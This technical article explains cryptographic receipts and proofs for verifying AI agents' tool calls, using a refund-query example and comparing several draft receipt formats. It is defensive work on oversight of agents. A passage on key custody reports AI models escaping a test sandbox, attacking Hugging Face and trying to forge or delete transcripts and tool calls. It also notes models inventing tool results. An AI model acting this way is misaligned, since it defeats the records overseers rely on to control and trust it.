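# Verifying AI Tool Use with Cryptography: Proofs of Computation and Signed Input-Output Commitments

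## What there is to verify in a tool call

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to read a database, run code or fetch a web page. It uses that software through tool calls, each of which consists of a request from an AI agent to outside software and the result. The agent is made up of a language model and a runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Companies and private users now give agents work such as bookkeeping and correspondence, so someone may later need to know whether a particular call happened, what it returned and whether the tool computed the answer correctly.

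Cryptography offers two main kinds of evidence on these points, and they establish different facts. A receipt, or signed input-output commitment, is a signed record that fixes what went into a tool and what came out. A computation proof shows that an output came from running a stated program on a given input. Receipts take little computing to produce, but producing a computation proof usually takes far more computing than running the program itself.

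### The path of one call

A company records its refunds in a database and gives an agent a tool for querying it. A manager asks the agent for total refunds in March. The database holds four rows for that month (1,200, 950, 1,470 and 500), so the correct total is 4,120. A faulty or rigged version of the tool returns 4,210.

The call begins as text. The runtime has given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the form of the arguments. The model picks the refund tool and writes a structured request. In the format described in *Handle tool calls*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input object. Here the name might be `total_refunds` and the input `month: March`. Nothing has happened in the database yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything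 itself.

The runtime passes the arguments from the request to the tool. If the tool is on a separate server, the two sides need an agreed format, such as the Model Context Protocol, a published standard. Under this protocol, the runtime sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server replies with content and a flag that marks errors (*Tools*, 2026). The refund tool adds up the four rows and returns 4,120. The runtime copies this number into a new message for the model, with the identifier of the original request, and the model answers that refunds in March came to 4,120.

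The model and the tool communicate only through the runtime, which writes the messages each receives. The runtime can therefore change the model's request or the tool's result without either end detecting it. The model also cannot see how the tool works. It receives only the schema and the result, and cannot tell from them whether a result of 4,210 should have been 4,120.

The Model Context Protocol's safeguards help only a little here. A tool may publish an output schema, and the protocol advises the client, the part of the runtime that communicates with the server, to validate results against it. Validation catches a word where a number should be, but it would accept 4,210 whether or not that is the correct figure. The protocol also advises clients to log tool use for audit, but the log is then kept by a party the auditor may want to check.

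### Who could lie or fail

Five parties are involved in the refund query: the model, the runtime, the tool operator who runs the database tool, the user (the manager) and perhaps an outside auditor who examines the query months later. One organisation may fill several of these roles. For example, when a developer switches on Anthropic's web search or code execution, Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers and normally feeds the output to the model before any response reaches the developer's application. One company is then responsible for the model, the tool and the software that connects them.

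A model can invent or misread a result without anyone intending it. Whoever controls the runtime can do much more. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, call this party the host and treat it as their main adversary. The host can swap in another model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, or disclose only the results that suit it. They report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, though the evidence they cite is a 2024 post on X. Even an honest host's records can be worthless. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that a bug or a prompt injection (text planted in an agent's input to redirect it) can corrupt the agent, and that the code that misbehaves also writes the activity log.

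The tool operator can return a wrong total, by mistake or on purpose. Users can lie too. For example, a manager who acted on a wrong figure may later falsely claim that the agent supplied it. An auditor has less opportunity to falsify anything but may learn too much. Grigor and colleagues assume a verifier who follows the rules but may still try to extract secrets, such as access keys or the model's private instructions, from the evidence. In the refund case, the secret to protect would be customers' individual refunds.

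Designers of verification schemes must choose whom to trust. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, trusts the runtime but not the model. Figuera distrusts the agent and its operator, and relies on the services that the agent calls, at least one of which must be honest. Grigor and colleagues distrust the host and assume that tools and model services behave as specified. So none of the three schemes is designed to catch a tool operator's arithmetic errors, such as the one in the refund example. Basu says explicitly that the receipt for a call is valid even if the tool returns incorrect data.

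### Four claims behind one answer

A manager who reads "refunds in March came to 4,120" and takes it as the verified result of a database query accepts four claims at once:

1. The recorded exchange took place (the exchange claim).
2. The output is what the stated program gives on that input (the computation claim).
3. The agent's report matches the output (the report claim).
4. The output is true of the world (the world claim).

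Basu makes a similar distinction using an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent may never have called the email service, the service may not have returned three messages, and "about the deadline" may be the model's own inference. Each layer can fail independently of the others, as with the refunds.

Suppose the database connection was down, and the runtime filled in 4,120 from an old spreadsheet and logged a query it had never sent. The exchange claim is then false, even though the figure is right and the agent repeats it faithfully. Language models sometimes cause the same failure themselves by inventing results for calls they never made.

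For the computation claim, Grigor and colleagues supply a convenient notation. They model a tool as a function from strings to strings and define, for each tool t, the relation

R_t = {(x, r) : r = tool_t(x)}

R_t is the set of all pairs (x, r) in which r is exactly what the tool t returns on input x. The computation claim is that the recorded pair belongs to R_t.

The input x has to include the data as well as the query. If x were only the question "total refunds in March", the tool would not be a function of x, because the answer would change when a clerk entered another refund. So x = (q, D), where q is the query and D is the list of rows (1,200, 950, 1,470, 500). Then tool_t(x) = 1,200 + 950 + 1,470 + 500 = 4,120, so the pair (x, 4,120) belongs to R_t and the pair (x, 4,210) does not. A price feed or a web search is harder to treat this way, since the underlying data may have changed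 by the time anyone checks. Grigor and colleagues note that such sources complicate methods that depend on repeating the computation.

Someone must also specify the program. The subscript in R_t refers to one function, but a tool's definition under the Model Context Protocol consists mainly of a name, a description and schemas. A description such as "returns total refunds for a month" doesn't specify whether the tool counts refunds by the date the customer requested them or the date the company paid them. Two programs could both fit this description and return different totals, so the computation claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies which program it refers to.

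Whether a pair belongs to R_t is a mathematical fact that does not depend on anyone having made the call. A person who knows the four rows can write down (x, 4,120) without using the tool. The computation claim therefore does not imply the exchange claim. Grigor and colleagues add a separate requirement that an authentic output come from an actual run of the agent, not from a plausible record composed afterwards. The exchange claim does not imply the computation claim either. When the faulty tool returns 4,210, the exchange claim is true because the tool received that query and gave that answer, but the computation claim is false.

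The report claim concerns the last step, from the tool's output to the agent's sentence. It is false if the tool returns 4,120 and the agent writes 4,210, wrongly gives 4,120 as the total for April, or says the database shows refunds rising when the tool returned only one month's figure. Errors can also cancel, so a correct answer is rather weak evidence that the steps behind it were correct. If the tool wrongly returns 4,210 and the agent transposes the digits back to 4,120, the manager reads the right total even though the computation claim and the report claim are both false.

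That leaves the world claim. Suppose a clerk typed 1,470 for a refund that was 1,740. The tool adds the rows correctly and the agent accurately reports the tool's total of 4,120, but the company paid out 4,390. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the database with a bank statement or some other record of what the company paid, because inspecting the software won't reveal it.

### The cryptographic building blocks

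Receipts and computation proofs use a few standard constructions, the simplest of which is the hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one number or an entire database. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different hash. Finding two inputs with the same hash is also infeasible. A verifier who holds the hash of the output 4,120 and later receives 4,210 can therefore detect the substitution by hashing the received value and comparing the two hashes.

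A commitment is a short value that fixes data now so that someone can check them later. It may also hide the data until then. A bare hash fixes the data but hides them poorly if they are easy to guess. If the data are a whole number below 10,000, for example, an auditor could hash all ten thousand possibilities and look for the match. To prevent this, the owner usually hashes the data together with a long random number, keeps that number secret, and discloses it with the data to open the commitment. Without the random number, an outsider has no practical way to test guesses.

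Neither a hash nor a commitment shows who made it. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a checksum computed from the message and a secret key, so two parties who share the key can detect any alteration by an outsider. But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If the company and its auditor share a key, a court cannot tell from a MAC on the figure 4,210 which of them produced it. Under one definition in NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, MACs provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, the property that the maker of a message cannot later disown it. This distinction matters when reading Basu, who describes receipts as "signed" although they carry MACs.

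A digital signature provides non-repudiation by using two keys. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the recipient can therefore use the signature as evidence before a third party. The standard also stresses that the signer must keep the private key secret, since a thief who has it can sign anything. A signature establishes only the origin of the data, so a tool operator can validly sign an incorrect result.

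With a Merkle tree, the company can commit to a whole list with one hash, and a verifier can still check a single entry. For the four refund rows, the company hashes each row to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a with b to get e, c with d to get f, and e with f to get the root. A change to any row changes the root. To show that 1,470 is on the list, the company provides that row and the hashes d and e. The verifier hashes 1,470 to get c, hashes c with d to get f, hashes e with f, and compares the result with the root, without seeing the other three rows. (If those rows are guessable, each needs its own random number, as a commitment does.) For a list of a million rows, the company would need to provide only about twenty hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses this construction for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, with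 entries and inner nodes hashed slightly differently so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

### Which claim each kind of evidence addresses

A receipt addresses the exchange claim, but it establishes only that the holder of a certain key recorded this input and this output. A dishonest signer can record an exchange that never happened. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed records of an agent's authorisation decisions, acknowledges the same limit: its receipts cannot independently prove the host's honesty or the order in which the host carried out its steps. A receipt also helps with the report claim, since it fixes the output with which anyone can compare the agent's sentence. A computation proof addresses the computation claim. It shows that the pair (x, r) belongs to R_t, so a cheating tool operator has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for 4,210. In its zero-knowledge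 form, it does this without disclosing the rows. A computation proof alone does not establish that an agent ever sent the query. Neither kind of evidence protects against the clerk who typed 1,470 for 1,740, because the receipt and the proof for 4,120 would both be valid.

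## How a signed input-output commitment is made and checked

A receipt for the refund query is a short record in JSON, the text format most web software uses to exchange data, with a digital signature attached. Most formats that developers proposed in 2026 hash the input, hash the output, and sign the hashes together with a few facts about the call. They differ in how they handle salts, timestamps and error flags, which affects what an auditor can do with the receipt months later. In the example that follows, the tool operator's server signs the receipt. The runtime or a proxy could hold the key instead, and the receipt would then be that party's statement about the call.

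### Building the receipt

The signer has to decide exactly which bytes to hash. One program may write the refund query as `{"month":"March"}` and another as `{ "month": "March" }`. Both mean the same thing, but the extra spaces change the bytes and give an unrelated hash. The same total can also be written as 4120, 4120.0 or 4.12e3. An auditor whose software re-encodes the saved data differently would find a mismatch and might accuse an honest operator of tampering.

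The usual remedy is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published set of rules that gives each JSON value a single written form, with no optional spaces, sorted member names and one notation for numbers. For plain text, there is still a choice between hashing the text alone and hashing its JSON form, which includes quotation marks. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) gives the example of the word "hello". Its five bytes have a SHA-256 hash that begins 2cf24dba, while the seven bytes of its JSON form have a hash that begins 5aa762ae. XAIP receipts use the five-byte version. As a result, the text "4120" and the number 4120 have the same hash, because both are encoded as the same four bytes. This hardly matters for a refund total, but it could matter for software that treats text and numbers differently.

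A refund total is also easy to guess, so the signer should hash it together with a secret random number, called a salt. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a format for this called Acta. The signer puts the field's name, the salt and the value into a small JSON object, canonicalises the object and hashes it. For the refund total, the object would have the name `output`, a long random salt and the value 4120. Including the name prevents anyone from passing off a committed output as a committed input. The layout also keeps the quotation marks around text, so "4120" and 4120 now hash differently.

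The signer does this for the input and the output, then adds the facts of the call:

```
{
  "call_id": "refunds-0042",
  "executed": true,
  "input_commitment": "(64 hexadecimal digits)",
  "output_commitment": "(64 hexadecimal digits)",
  "signer": "refund-tool",
  "succeeded": true,
  "time": "2026-04-02T09:15:00.000Z",
  "tool": "total_refunds"
}
```

The signer then canonicalises the whole record and signs the resulting bytes, typically with Ed25519, which produces a 64-byte signature. The signature goes alongside the record because it cannot cover itself. The signer and verifier must agree exactly on which bytes are signed. In the April 2026 revision of Acta, Farley told implementers in one place to sign the canonical text and in another to sign a SHA-256 hash of it. Both procedures are secure, but a verifier who follows one will reject every honest receipt made under the other. The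 August revision forbids the extra hash.

Finally, someone has to store the receipt along with the original input, the original output and both salts. Hashes can't be reversed, so if the company deletes the originals and salts, an auditor can still confirm that the operator signed the receipt but can't tell whether the total was 4,120 or 4,210. Acta has an optional field for the hash of a large input or output, with an optional preview of its first 256 characters. The preview might help an auditor find the right file among thousands, but it would reveal a short value such as a refund total in full.

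### Checking the receipt

An auditor who receives the record, its signature and the original data works through six steps:

1. Obtain the signer's public key from somewhere other than the receipt.
2. Rebuild the canonical record from the fields exactly as they arrived.
3. Verify the signature on that record with the public key.
4. Check the record's form, for example that the hashes have their full length and the flags do not contradict each other.
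5. Check that the call identifier and the time fit the query in question, and that nobody has already presented this receipt for another call.
6. Combine the disclosed input and output with their salts, hash them, and compare the results with the two commitments.

The auditor needs to obtain the key separately because anyone can generate a key pair, write a receipt in the refund tool's name and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would verify. Farley calls a signature under such a key "strictly worse than no signature at all", since it gives false assurance, and added the rule after a public test exposed the gap in an earlier revision. The auditor can, for example, take the key from a list on the company's authenticated website or use one that their own organisation configured beforehand.

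xkumakichi tells verifiers to use the signer's current set of keys, not the set from the day of signing. This protects against a stolen key that the owner has since withdrawn, but a receipt signed in March may stop verifying once the operator retires the key in June, unless the old key stays on the list. In *AEX*, a design for signed records of exchanges with hosted language models, Guan (2026) advises signers to keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to check a record.

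Rebuilding the record "exactly as received" can fail when the text contains accented letters. Unicode, the standard encoding for text, often allows two byte sequences for the same accented letter, and some databases silently convert one to the other. If a tool name contains such a letter, this conversion could make a legitimate signature fail verification, so XAIP verifiers must not normalise text before checking the signature.

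Suppose the faulty tool returns 4,210 instead of the correct 4,120. Its server commits to the query and to 4,210, sets `executed` and `succeeded` to true because the program ran and raised no error, and signs the record. The auditor fetches the right key and verifies the signature. The record's form is correct, the identifier and time match, and 4,210 with its salt hashes to the output commitment, so the wrong figure passes every check. If someone in the accounts department later corrects the stored figure to 4,120, the hash check fails because the corrected figure doesn't match the commitment.

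*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes an open-source proxy that sits between the runtime and the tool servers and signs a receipt for every call. Maxwell altered the contents of 200 signed receipts, and the checking software rejected all 200. But when a malicious or buggy server falsely reports success, the result is, in Maxwell's words, "a validly signed false receipt".

### What a valid receipt guarantees

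Write q for the query, r for the returned total, s₁ and s₂ for the two salts, and H for the hash function. The signed record m contains the commitments

c_in = H(s₁, q)  and  c_out = H(s₂, r)

The guarantee assumes that H is collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. It also assumes that signatures are unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a record that the key holder has not signed. If both assumptions hold and the auditor's checks succeed, then, except with negligible probability, the key holder signed a record that commits to q and r and to no other pair.

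To see why, suppose the operator has signed only the receipt for 4,210, and someone persuades the auditor to accept 4,120 for that call. If the operator never signed the record the auditor saw, someone has forged a signature. If the operator did sign it, then 4,120 and 4,210, each with some salt, hash to the same commitment, so someone has found a collision. The assumptions rule out both the forgery and the collision.

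A signing algorithm accepts any string of bytes, so a valid signature does not prove that r = tool_t(x), the relation that makes the computation claim true, or even that the tool ran. It shows that the key holder vouched for this pair of hashes. The time, the flags and the tool's name are also supported only by that signature. Guan notes a corresponding limit for AEX, where a valid record from a malicious signer proves only that this signer vouched for the relation between request and output.

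The receipt may not commit to everything the tool used. The full input x consists of the query q and the four database rows, but the runtime sends only the query, and a receipt in any of these formats would ordinarily hash only the data exchanged between the two sides. An operator who wants the total to be checkable later can include a commitment to the rows in the receipt, such as the root of a Merkle tree. An auditor who is given the rows could then add them up and find that 4,210 is wrong. The receipt would stop the operator from substituting other rows afterwards, but the auditor would still have to redo the addition to find the error.

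Collision resistance also depends on using the whole hash. Some early XAIP software kept only 16 of the 64 hexadecimal digits, and xkumakichi warns that finding a collision then takes roughly 2³² attempts. An ordinary computer can make that many attempts, about four billion. A dishonest signer who picks the salts could search for a pair that gives 4,120 and 4,210 the same shortened hash, sign once, and later reveal whichever figure suited them. XAIP verifiers must now reject shortened hashes in current receipts, even if the signature is valid.

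A second signature adds only limited assurance. XAIP lets the caller, which delegated the task to the agent, sign the same record as the agent. An agent acting alone then cannot fabricate a co-signed receipt for work the caller never delegated. But the two can collude, and their signatures are not independent if one company runs both or both keys are held in one process. A caller may also sign without checking the record. xkumakichi recommends that callers at least recompute the input hash before signing, since a caller who signs anything "adds attribution but no verification".

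### Replay, status flags and salts

A valid receipt stays valid when copied. Suppose the tool correctly returns 4,120 on the morning of 2 April. In the afternoon a clerk enters a late March refund of 300, which raises the total to 4,420. When the manager asks again, a dishonest runtime skips the query and returns the morning's figure and receipt, whose signature and hashes are still valid.

A nonce, a random number used only once, prevents an old receipt from being reused. The manager's software sends a new nonce with each query and accepts only a receipt whose signed record contains it. An earlier receipt cannot contain the new nonce because nobody had chosen it yet. Alternatively, the signer can include a counter that increases by one with every receipt. The verifier must remember the last number to refuse a repeat, but can also see gaps in the sequence.

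XAIP has neither. Verifiers should instead limit a receipt's age and reject any signature they have seen before. This mostly works, but Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same record, so two real calls that agree in every field, including the millisecond, look like a single call. Acta has a timestamp and an optional nonce. Farley recommends a default limit of 24 hours for a receipt presented as proof of a current permission. That limit would let the morning's receipt through in the refund example. Farley advises against any age limit for audits, since it would exclude the records the auditor needs to examine.

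The two status flags distinguish calls that fail before the tool starts from calls that fail after, which a single "failed" flag would not do. The difference matters most when the tool changes something. For example, if the server rejects a refund request because the amount is missing, the agent can safely correct the request and try again. But if the server crashes while the tool is paying the refund, the money may already have left the account, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

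Maxwell uses one flag for whether the tool executed and another for whether the call succeeded. A normal result sets both to true, and a rejection before execution sets both to false. If the tool reports an error or the server crashes during the call, only the execution flag is true. In a test with 40 calls, ten of each kind, the proxy classified all of them correctly. Where an error is ambiguous, the proxy assumes that the tool ran, which is safer when a repeat could do harm. XAIP has only a success flag and a failure type. One failure type, `validation`, covers both bad input and bad output, so a reader of that receipt can't tell whether the tool ran.

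The main type of Acta receipt records a decision about permission. If a policy allows the agent to query refunds, the receipt reads "allow", but Farley says this must not be taken to mean that the query took place. Evidence that the tool ran requires another receipt, issued after the call returns and linked to the original decision.

Without a salt, a laptop can try every refund total below one million against the output hash in about a second. With a secret salt of 16 random bytes, the minimum in Acta's scheme, the search must cover 2¹²⁸ salts for each possible total. Each field also needs its own salt. If the query and the total shared one, the company would reveal it when opening the commitment to the query, and the recipient could then use it to test guesses about the total.

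XAIP leaves the hashes unsalted, so identical results produce identical hashes even in receipts from unrelated companies, and an auditor can compare them without seeing the data. However, xkumakichi acknowledges that anyone who can guess a value can confirm it. That risk may be worth taking for a long document, but hardly for a refund total, which is much easier to guess.

A nonce has to be new, whereas a salt has to be secret, so a nonce doesn't necessarily protect hashed content from guessing. In AEX, the client can supply a nonce, which goes into the hash of the request and which the signer sends back. This makes the request harder to guess for outsiders who see only the hash, but anyone who also obtains the nonce can test guesses as before. The hash of an ordinary, non-streamed response does not include the nonce, so an observer can still guess a short answer unless the response contains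 something unpredictable, such as a random identifier. A format meant to prevent both replay and guessing should therefore have separate fields for the nonce and the salt.

### Message authentication codes and signatures as evidence

Basu's tool receipts carry message authentication codes (MACs), and anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If only the auditor and the company hold the key, the auditor knows that the company made the MAC on the record for 4,210, because she did not make it herself. She cannot prove this to a court, because she could have made it too. If a third party also holds the key, she knows only that either the company or the third party made it.

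MACs work well for a runtime that makes receipts and checks them itself moments later, because they are simple and fast and no one else needs the key. But if a dispute brings in someone else, that person would need the key to check the old receipts and could then forge new ones.

A digital signature avoids this problem because a court or a customer needs only the public key to check the receipt. Maxwell uses the same separation of keys inside a single system, Epistemic Guard, which derives five Ed25519 key pairs for different kinds of record instead of sharing one secret key among all components. Its normal interface offers no way to sign the model's own prose.

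Outsiders still have to trust that the key belonged to the company and had not been stolen. A thief could backdate a receipt, since the signer fills in the date. A company could also disown a receipt it regrets by claiming that its key leaked. Farley's and xkumakichi's drafts both mention outside timestamps, which would show that a receipt existed before the alleged theft. Archived receipts face a longer-term risk because a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures. For new deployments, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature algorithm designed to resist such attacks.

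### Recent formats compared

XAIP is closest to the plain receipt described above, with one hash for the input, one for the output and a signature over both. Acta mainly records what a policy allowed, and a hash of the tool's input or output is optional.

AEX covers the exchange between the client and the provider of the language model, but its most useful idea would also suit tool calls. Software between client and server often rewrites requests. Suppose the manager's query gives only the month, and a gateway adds the year 2026. A single input hash could match the query the manager sent or the one the database ran, but not both, so one party would see a mismatch. Guan therefore uses a request commitment for what the client sent, an optional effective-request commitment for what the service executed, and an output commitment. The gateway signs its own small receipt linking the two requests,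 so an auditor can tell a declared change from a secret one. The client can also have the hash cover the absence of a field, so a gateway that secretly added a filter to exclude refunds under 1,000 would cause a mismatch.

AEX also handles answers that arrive in pieces, as text from a language model often does. The signer numbers and hashes each piece C_i to get H_i, then folds it into a running value:

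chain_i = SHA-256(chain_{i−1}, H_i)

The starting value depends on the request, and the signature covers the final value. Removing, reordering or changing any piece of the answer changes the final value, and a missing final signature shows that the answer was cut off early.

Epistemic Guard can read and write AER-1, a receipt format by Brennan Zambo. According to Maxwell, an AER-1 receipt holds the execution state, the arguments, identifiers for the call and session, and hashes of the input and output. Maxwell's software handled all 58 sample receipts in the format's official test kit correctly, accepting 22 and rejecting 36. When Epistemic Guard exports a receipt, it leaves its own signatures and the order of entries in its log, so a recipient who wants to check them also needs the log entry.

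| Format | What it commits to | Protection against replay | Record of execution | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAIP | Unsalted hashes of input and output | Age limit, refusal of repeated signatures | Success flag and failure type | Individual Internet-Draft, revision 03, expires 3 January 2027 |
| Acta | A policy decision; optionally a hash of input or output, and salted fields | Timestamp, optional nonce | Separate receipt after the call | Individual Internet-Draft, revision 03, expires 2 March 2027 |
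| AEX | Request, optional effective request, output | Optional client nonce | Whatever the response contains | Research paper with a prototype, March 2026 |
| AER-1 in Epistemic Guard | Hashes of input and output, with the arguments | Call and session identifiers, checked against the log | Separate flags for executed and succeeded | Internet-Draft, revision 26, work in progress |

None of the four is a standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit one, and it lapses after six months unless the author replaces it. "Individual" means that no IETF working group has adopted the text. The IETF's tracker shows no publication stream for xkumakichi's draft or for Farley's, so neither is on track to become a standard. Both are intended for "Informational" status, which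 would not make their formats standards even if the IETF published them. Rival proposals keep appearing. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), for example, ties the outcome of a decision to a hash of the request.

A company that adopts one of these formats now should expect the format's rules to change, as Acta's signing rule did between April and August. The current XAIP revision puts a version number inside the signed record, so nobody can alter the number without invalidating the signature. If a format has no such number, the company should archive the specification with the receipts. Otherwise, an auditor in 2030 may not know which bytes the signer signed.

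## Who holds the signing key, and how missing receipts are noticed

A receipt is a statement by whoever holds the signing key, so its value as evidence depends on who that is. In the refund example so far, the tool operator's server has held the key, which is unusual. Of the seven rival designs that Figuera surveyed in mid-2026, six give the key to the agent, its platform or a gateway that the agent's operator controls.

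Suppose the company rents its agent from a vendor, and a separate hosting firm runs the database and the refund tool. The vendor controls the runtime and is the agent's operator. The company is the agent's owner, meaning the agent acts on its behalf.

### Four places for the key

Basu gives the key to the runtime and keeps it from the model. A model that invents a refund query cannot make a receipt for it, and the runtime can tell when the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist. This shows whether the model made up a call, but it doesn't let the company check the vendor, because the vendor controls the runtime and can make a receipt for a query it never sent.

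Anyone who takes over the runtime can do the same, and agents themselves may try. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that the models had tried to forge, edit or delete transcripts and had limited success in forging tool calls.

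Moving the signing key to a separate proxy protects it from a hijacked agent. Maxwell's proxy removes the key from the settings it passes to the tool servers it starts, and no server received the key in the 40-call test. The proxy should also run under its own user account, since another program under the same account could read the key file. The receipts help the vendor's security team find out what a compromised agent did, but they give the company little protection against the vendor, which runs the proxy and can still forge them.

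If the hosting firm's server signs the receipts, the vendor can no longer forge them. If the tool returns 4,120 and the vendor reports 4,210, the firm's receipt shows that the vendor changed the figure. If the tool itself returned 4,210, the firm can't later deny it. But the firm can still sign false receipts. For example, a firm that charges per query could sign receipts for queries the agent never sent.

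Two signatures can settle a dispute between the vendor and the hosting firm. In Signet, open-source software for signing tool calls, the agent's side signs the request. According to the project's documentation, this shows an intent to call the tool with certain parameters, but not that the server received or executed the call. A later version lets the server sign its response with its own key. If the manager asked about March and got April's total, the signed request shows whether the vendor's runtime asked for the wrong month or the tool answered the wrong question. Neither side can forge the other's half, but the two can still collude, as with XAIP's co-signed receipts. (Figuera's comparison marks Signet as lacking signatures by the called service, although the accompanying text describes them.)

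*RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between agents, takes the signer into account when classifying evidence, so a tool's own receipt and a trace from a runner on trusted hardware belong to different classes. Neither class alone shows that the agent did the job it was paid for.

### How Sello delivers a receipt to the owner

If the hosting firm's receipt reaches the company only through the vendor, the vendor could discard it. In Sello, Figuera's protocol, the firm instead publishes the receipt in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes to an entry. The firm first encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it.

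The firm needs the company's public encryption key for this, but it deals only with the agent. If the agent supplied an unsigned key, a dishonest vendor could substitute its own. Sello therefore puts the company's key inside the authorisation token, the signed credential that the agent presents with each call. Changing the key invalidates the token's signature.

A refund query then goes through these steps:

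1. The agent sends the query and the token. The firm's server verifies the token's signature and reads the company's public key from it.
2. The server runs or refuses the query. It then writes a short record with hashes of the input and output, a status and the time.
3. The server encrypts the record to the company's key and signs the encrypted envelope with its own key.
4. The server submits the envelope to a log that the token names. The log returns an inclusion proof, the handful of hashes that connect one entry to the root of a Merkle tree.
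5. Later, the company hashes its own copy of the token and asks the log for all entries labelled with that hash.
6. For each entry, the company checks that the envelope names this log, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the firm's public key in a registry and verifies the signature.
7. The company decrypts the record and reads it.

The record contains only hashes, so the company still needs the original query and total to compare with them.

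Encryption hides an entry's contents, but anyone can still see which service signed it and which token hash it carries. Anyone who holds the token, including every service the agent has presented it to, can compute the hash and find every entry for that token. If the company loses its private key, it can never read its past receipts again.

Figuera measured the size and speed of signed receipts on an Apple M2 laptop under an ordinary working load, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts. A signed envelope takes 467 bytes, whatever the size of the query or the result. The server needed a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner needed 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and about 1.0 milliseconds to verify. At the median speed, creating receipts for 1,000 calls a second would keep one processor core busy almost half the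 time. Batch verification took 0.32 milliseconds per receipt, so an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These figures cover only the cryptography, because the test used a mock log inside the same program, with no network delay. A real log can take far longer. The new version of Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, collects entries into batches, so it takes a few seconds to respond, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. The tool can answer the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background, but if the server crashes before submitting it, the call may have taken place without leaving an entry.

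### Why the log's time decides when a key is revoked

Suppose a thief copies the hosting firm's signing key on 10 April, and the firm revokes the key on 12 April. On 15 April the thief signs a receipt for a query that never happened and dates it 2 April. The signature verifies, and because the receipt is dated before the revocation, a company that relied on that date would accept the forgery.

Sello uses the time when the log added the entry. The thief can write any date in the receipt but cannot insert an entry into last week's log. The company rejects every receipt signed with the revoked key whose log time is on or after the revocation time, so the forgery fails. A genuine receipt that entered the log on 2 April stays valid. Under XAIP's rule, verifiers use only the signer's current keys, so the company would have to reject the genuine receipt too.

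The rule doesn't reject forgeries that the thief logged between 10 and 12 April. It would also reject an honest receipt that the server signed just before the revocation but submitted after it. Because owners may keep a copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, they can learn of a revocation up to a day late.

The company also has to trust the log's clock. Sigstore, the open-source project behind Rekor, acknowledges in *Trusted Time in Sigstore* that the first version of Rekor took each entry's time from the log's internal clock and left it out of the Merkle tree, so someone could change it without detection. A thief who colluded with the log's operator could therefore still backdate a forgery. Sigstore's remedy is a separate timestamp authority, which signs the time together with the receipt's signature. Rekor v2 doesn't supply signed times, so anyone who runs Sello on it would need such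 an authority.

Sigstore already lets software use the log's time to check whether a short-lived certificate was valid when it was used to sign. This is a close precedent for using log time for revocation, which Figuera presents as new.

### Hash chains, counters and witnesses

An auditor usually wants to know about a whole set of calls, for example whether the agent paid any refunds in March that the company never approved. A folder of valid receipts isn't enough to tell, because someone may have removed one.

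A hash chain makes some removals visible. Each receipt m_i gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, m_i)

If the vendor removes or edits a receipt in the middle, the later hashes no longer match. If the vendor removes only the latest receipts, the remaining hashes still match. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Counters have the same weakness. If the vendor deletes receipts 41 and 42 from the end, the sequence stops at 40 and has no gap. A vendor who holds the signing key can also rewrite the chain from any point and sign it again.

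Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, claims that a verifier with only the records and the signer's public key can detect the deletion of any earlier receipt. But deletion of the last receipts in a chain can be detected only if something outside the chain fixes its length. One way is to regularly give an outside party the latest hash and the number of entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorisation service that runs separately from the agent, has an interface for this, which lets the operator deposit the hash in immutable storage. Receipts added after a deposit are unprotected until the next one.

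A public transparency log does something similar for many signers at once. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt belongs to the tree with a given root. But a dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one with the receipt and one without, and show them to different people. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that the log has only added entries since the last root they saw, then countersigning the new root. If the company accepts only countersigned roots, the operator can't remove an entry or keep a separate version for the company without the witnesses' help.

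All these methods protect receipts only after someone has recorded them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain, explicitly does not aim to guarantee a complete record. Brömme adds that a compromised runtime can suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute in the outside record.

### Calls that leave no receipt

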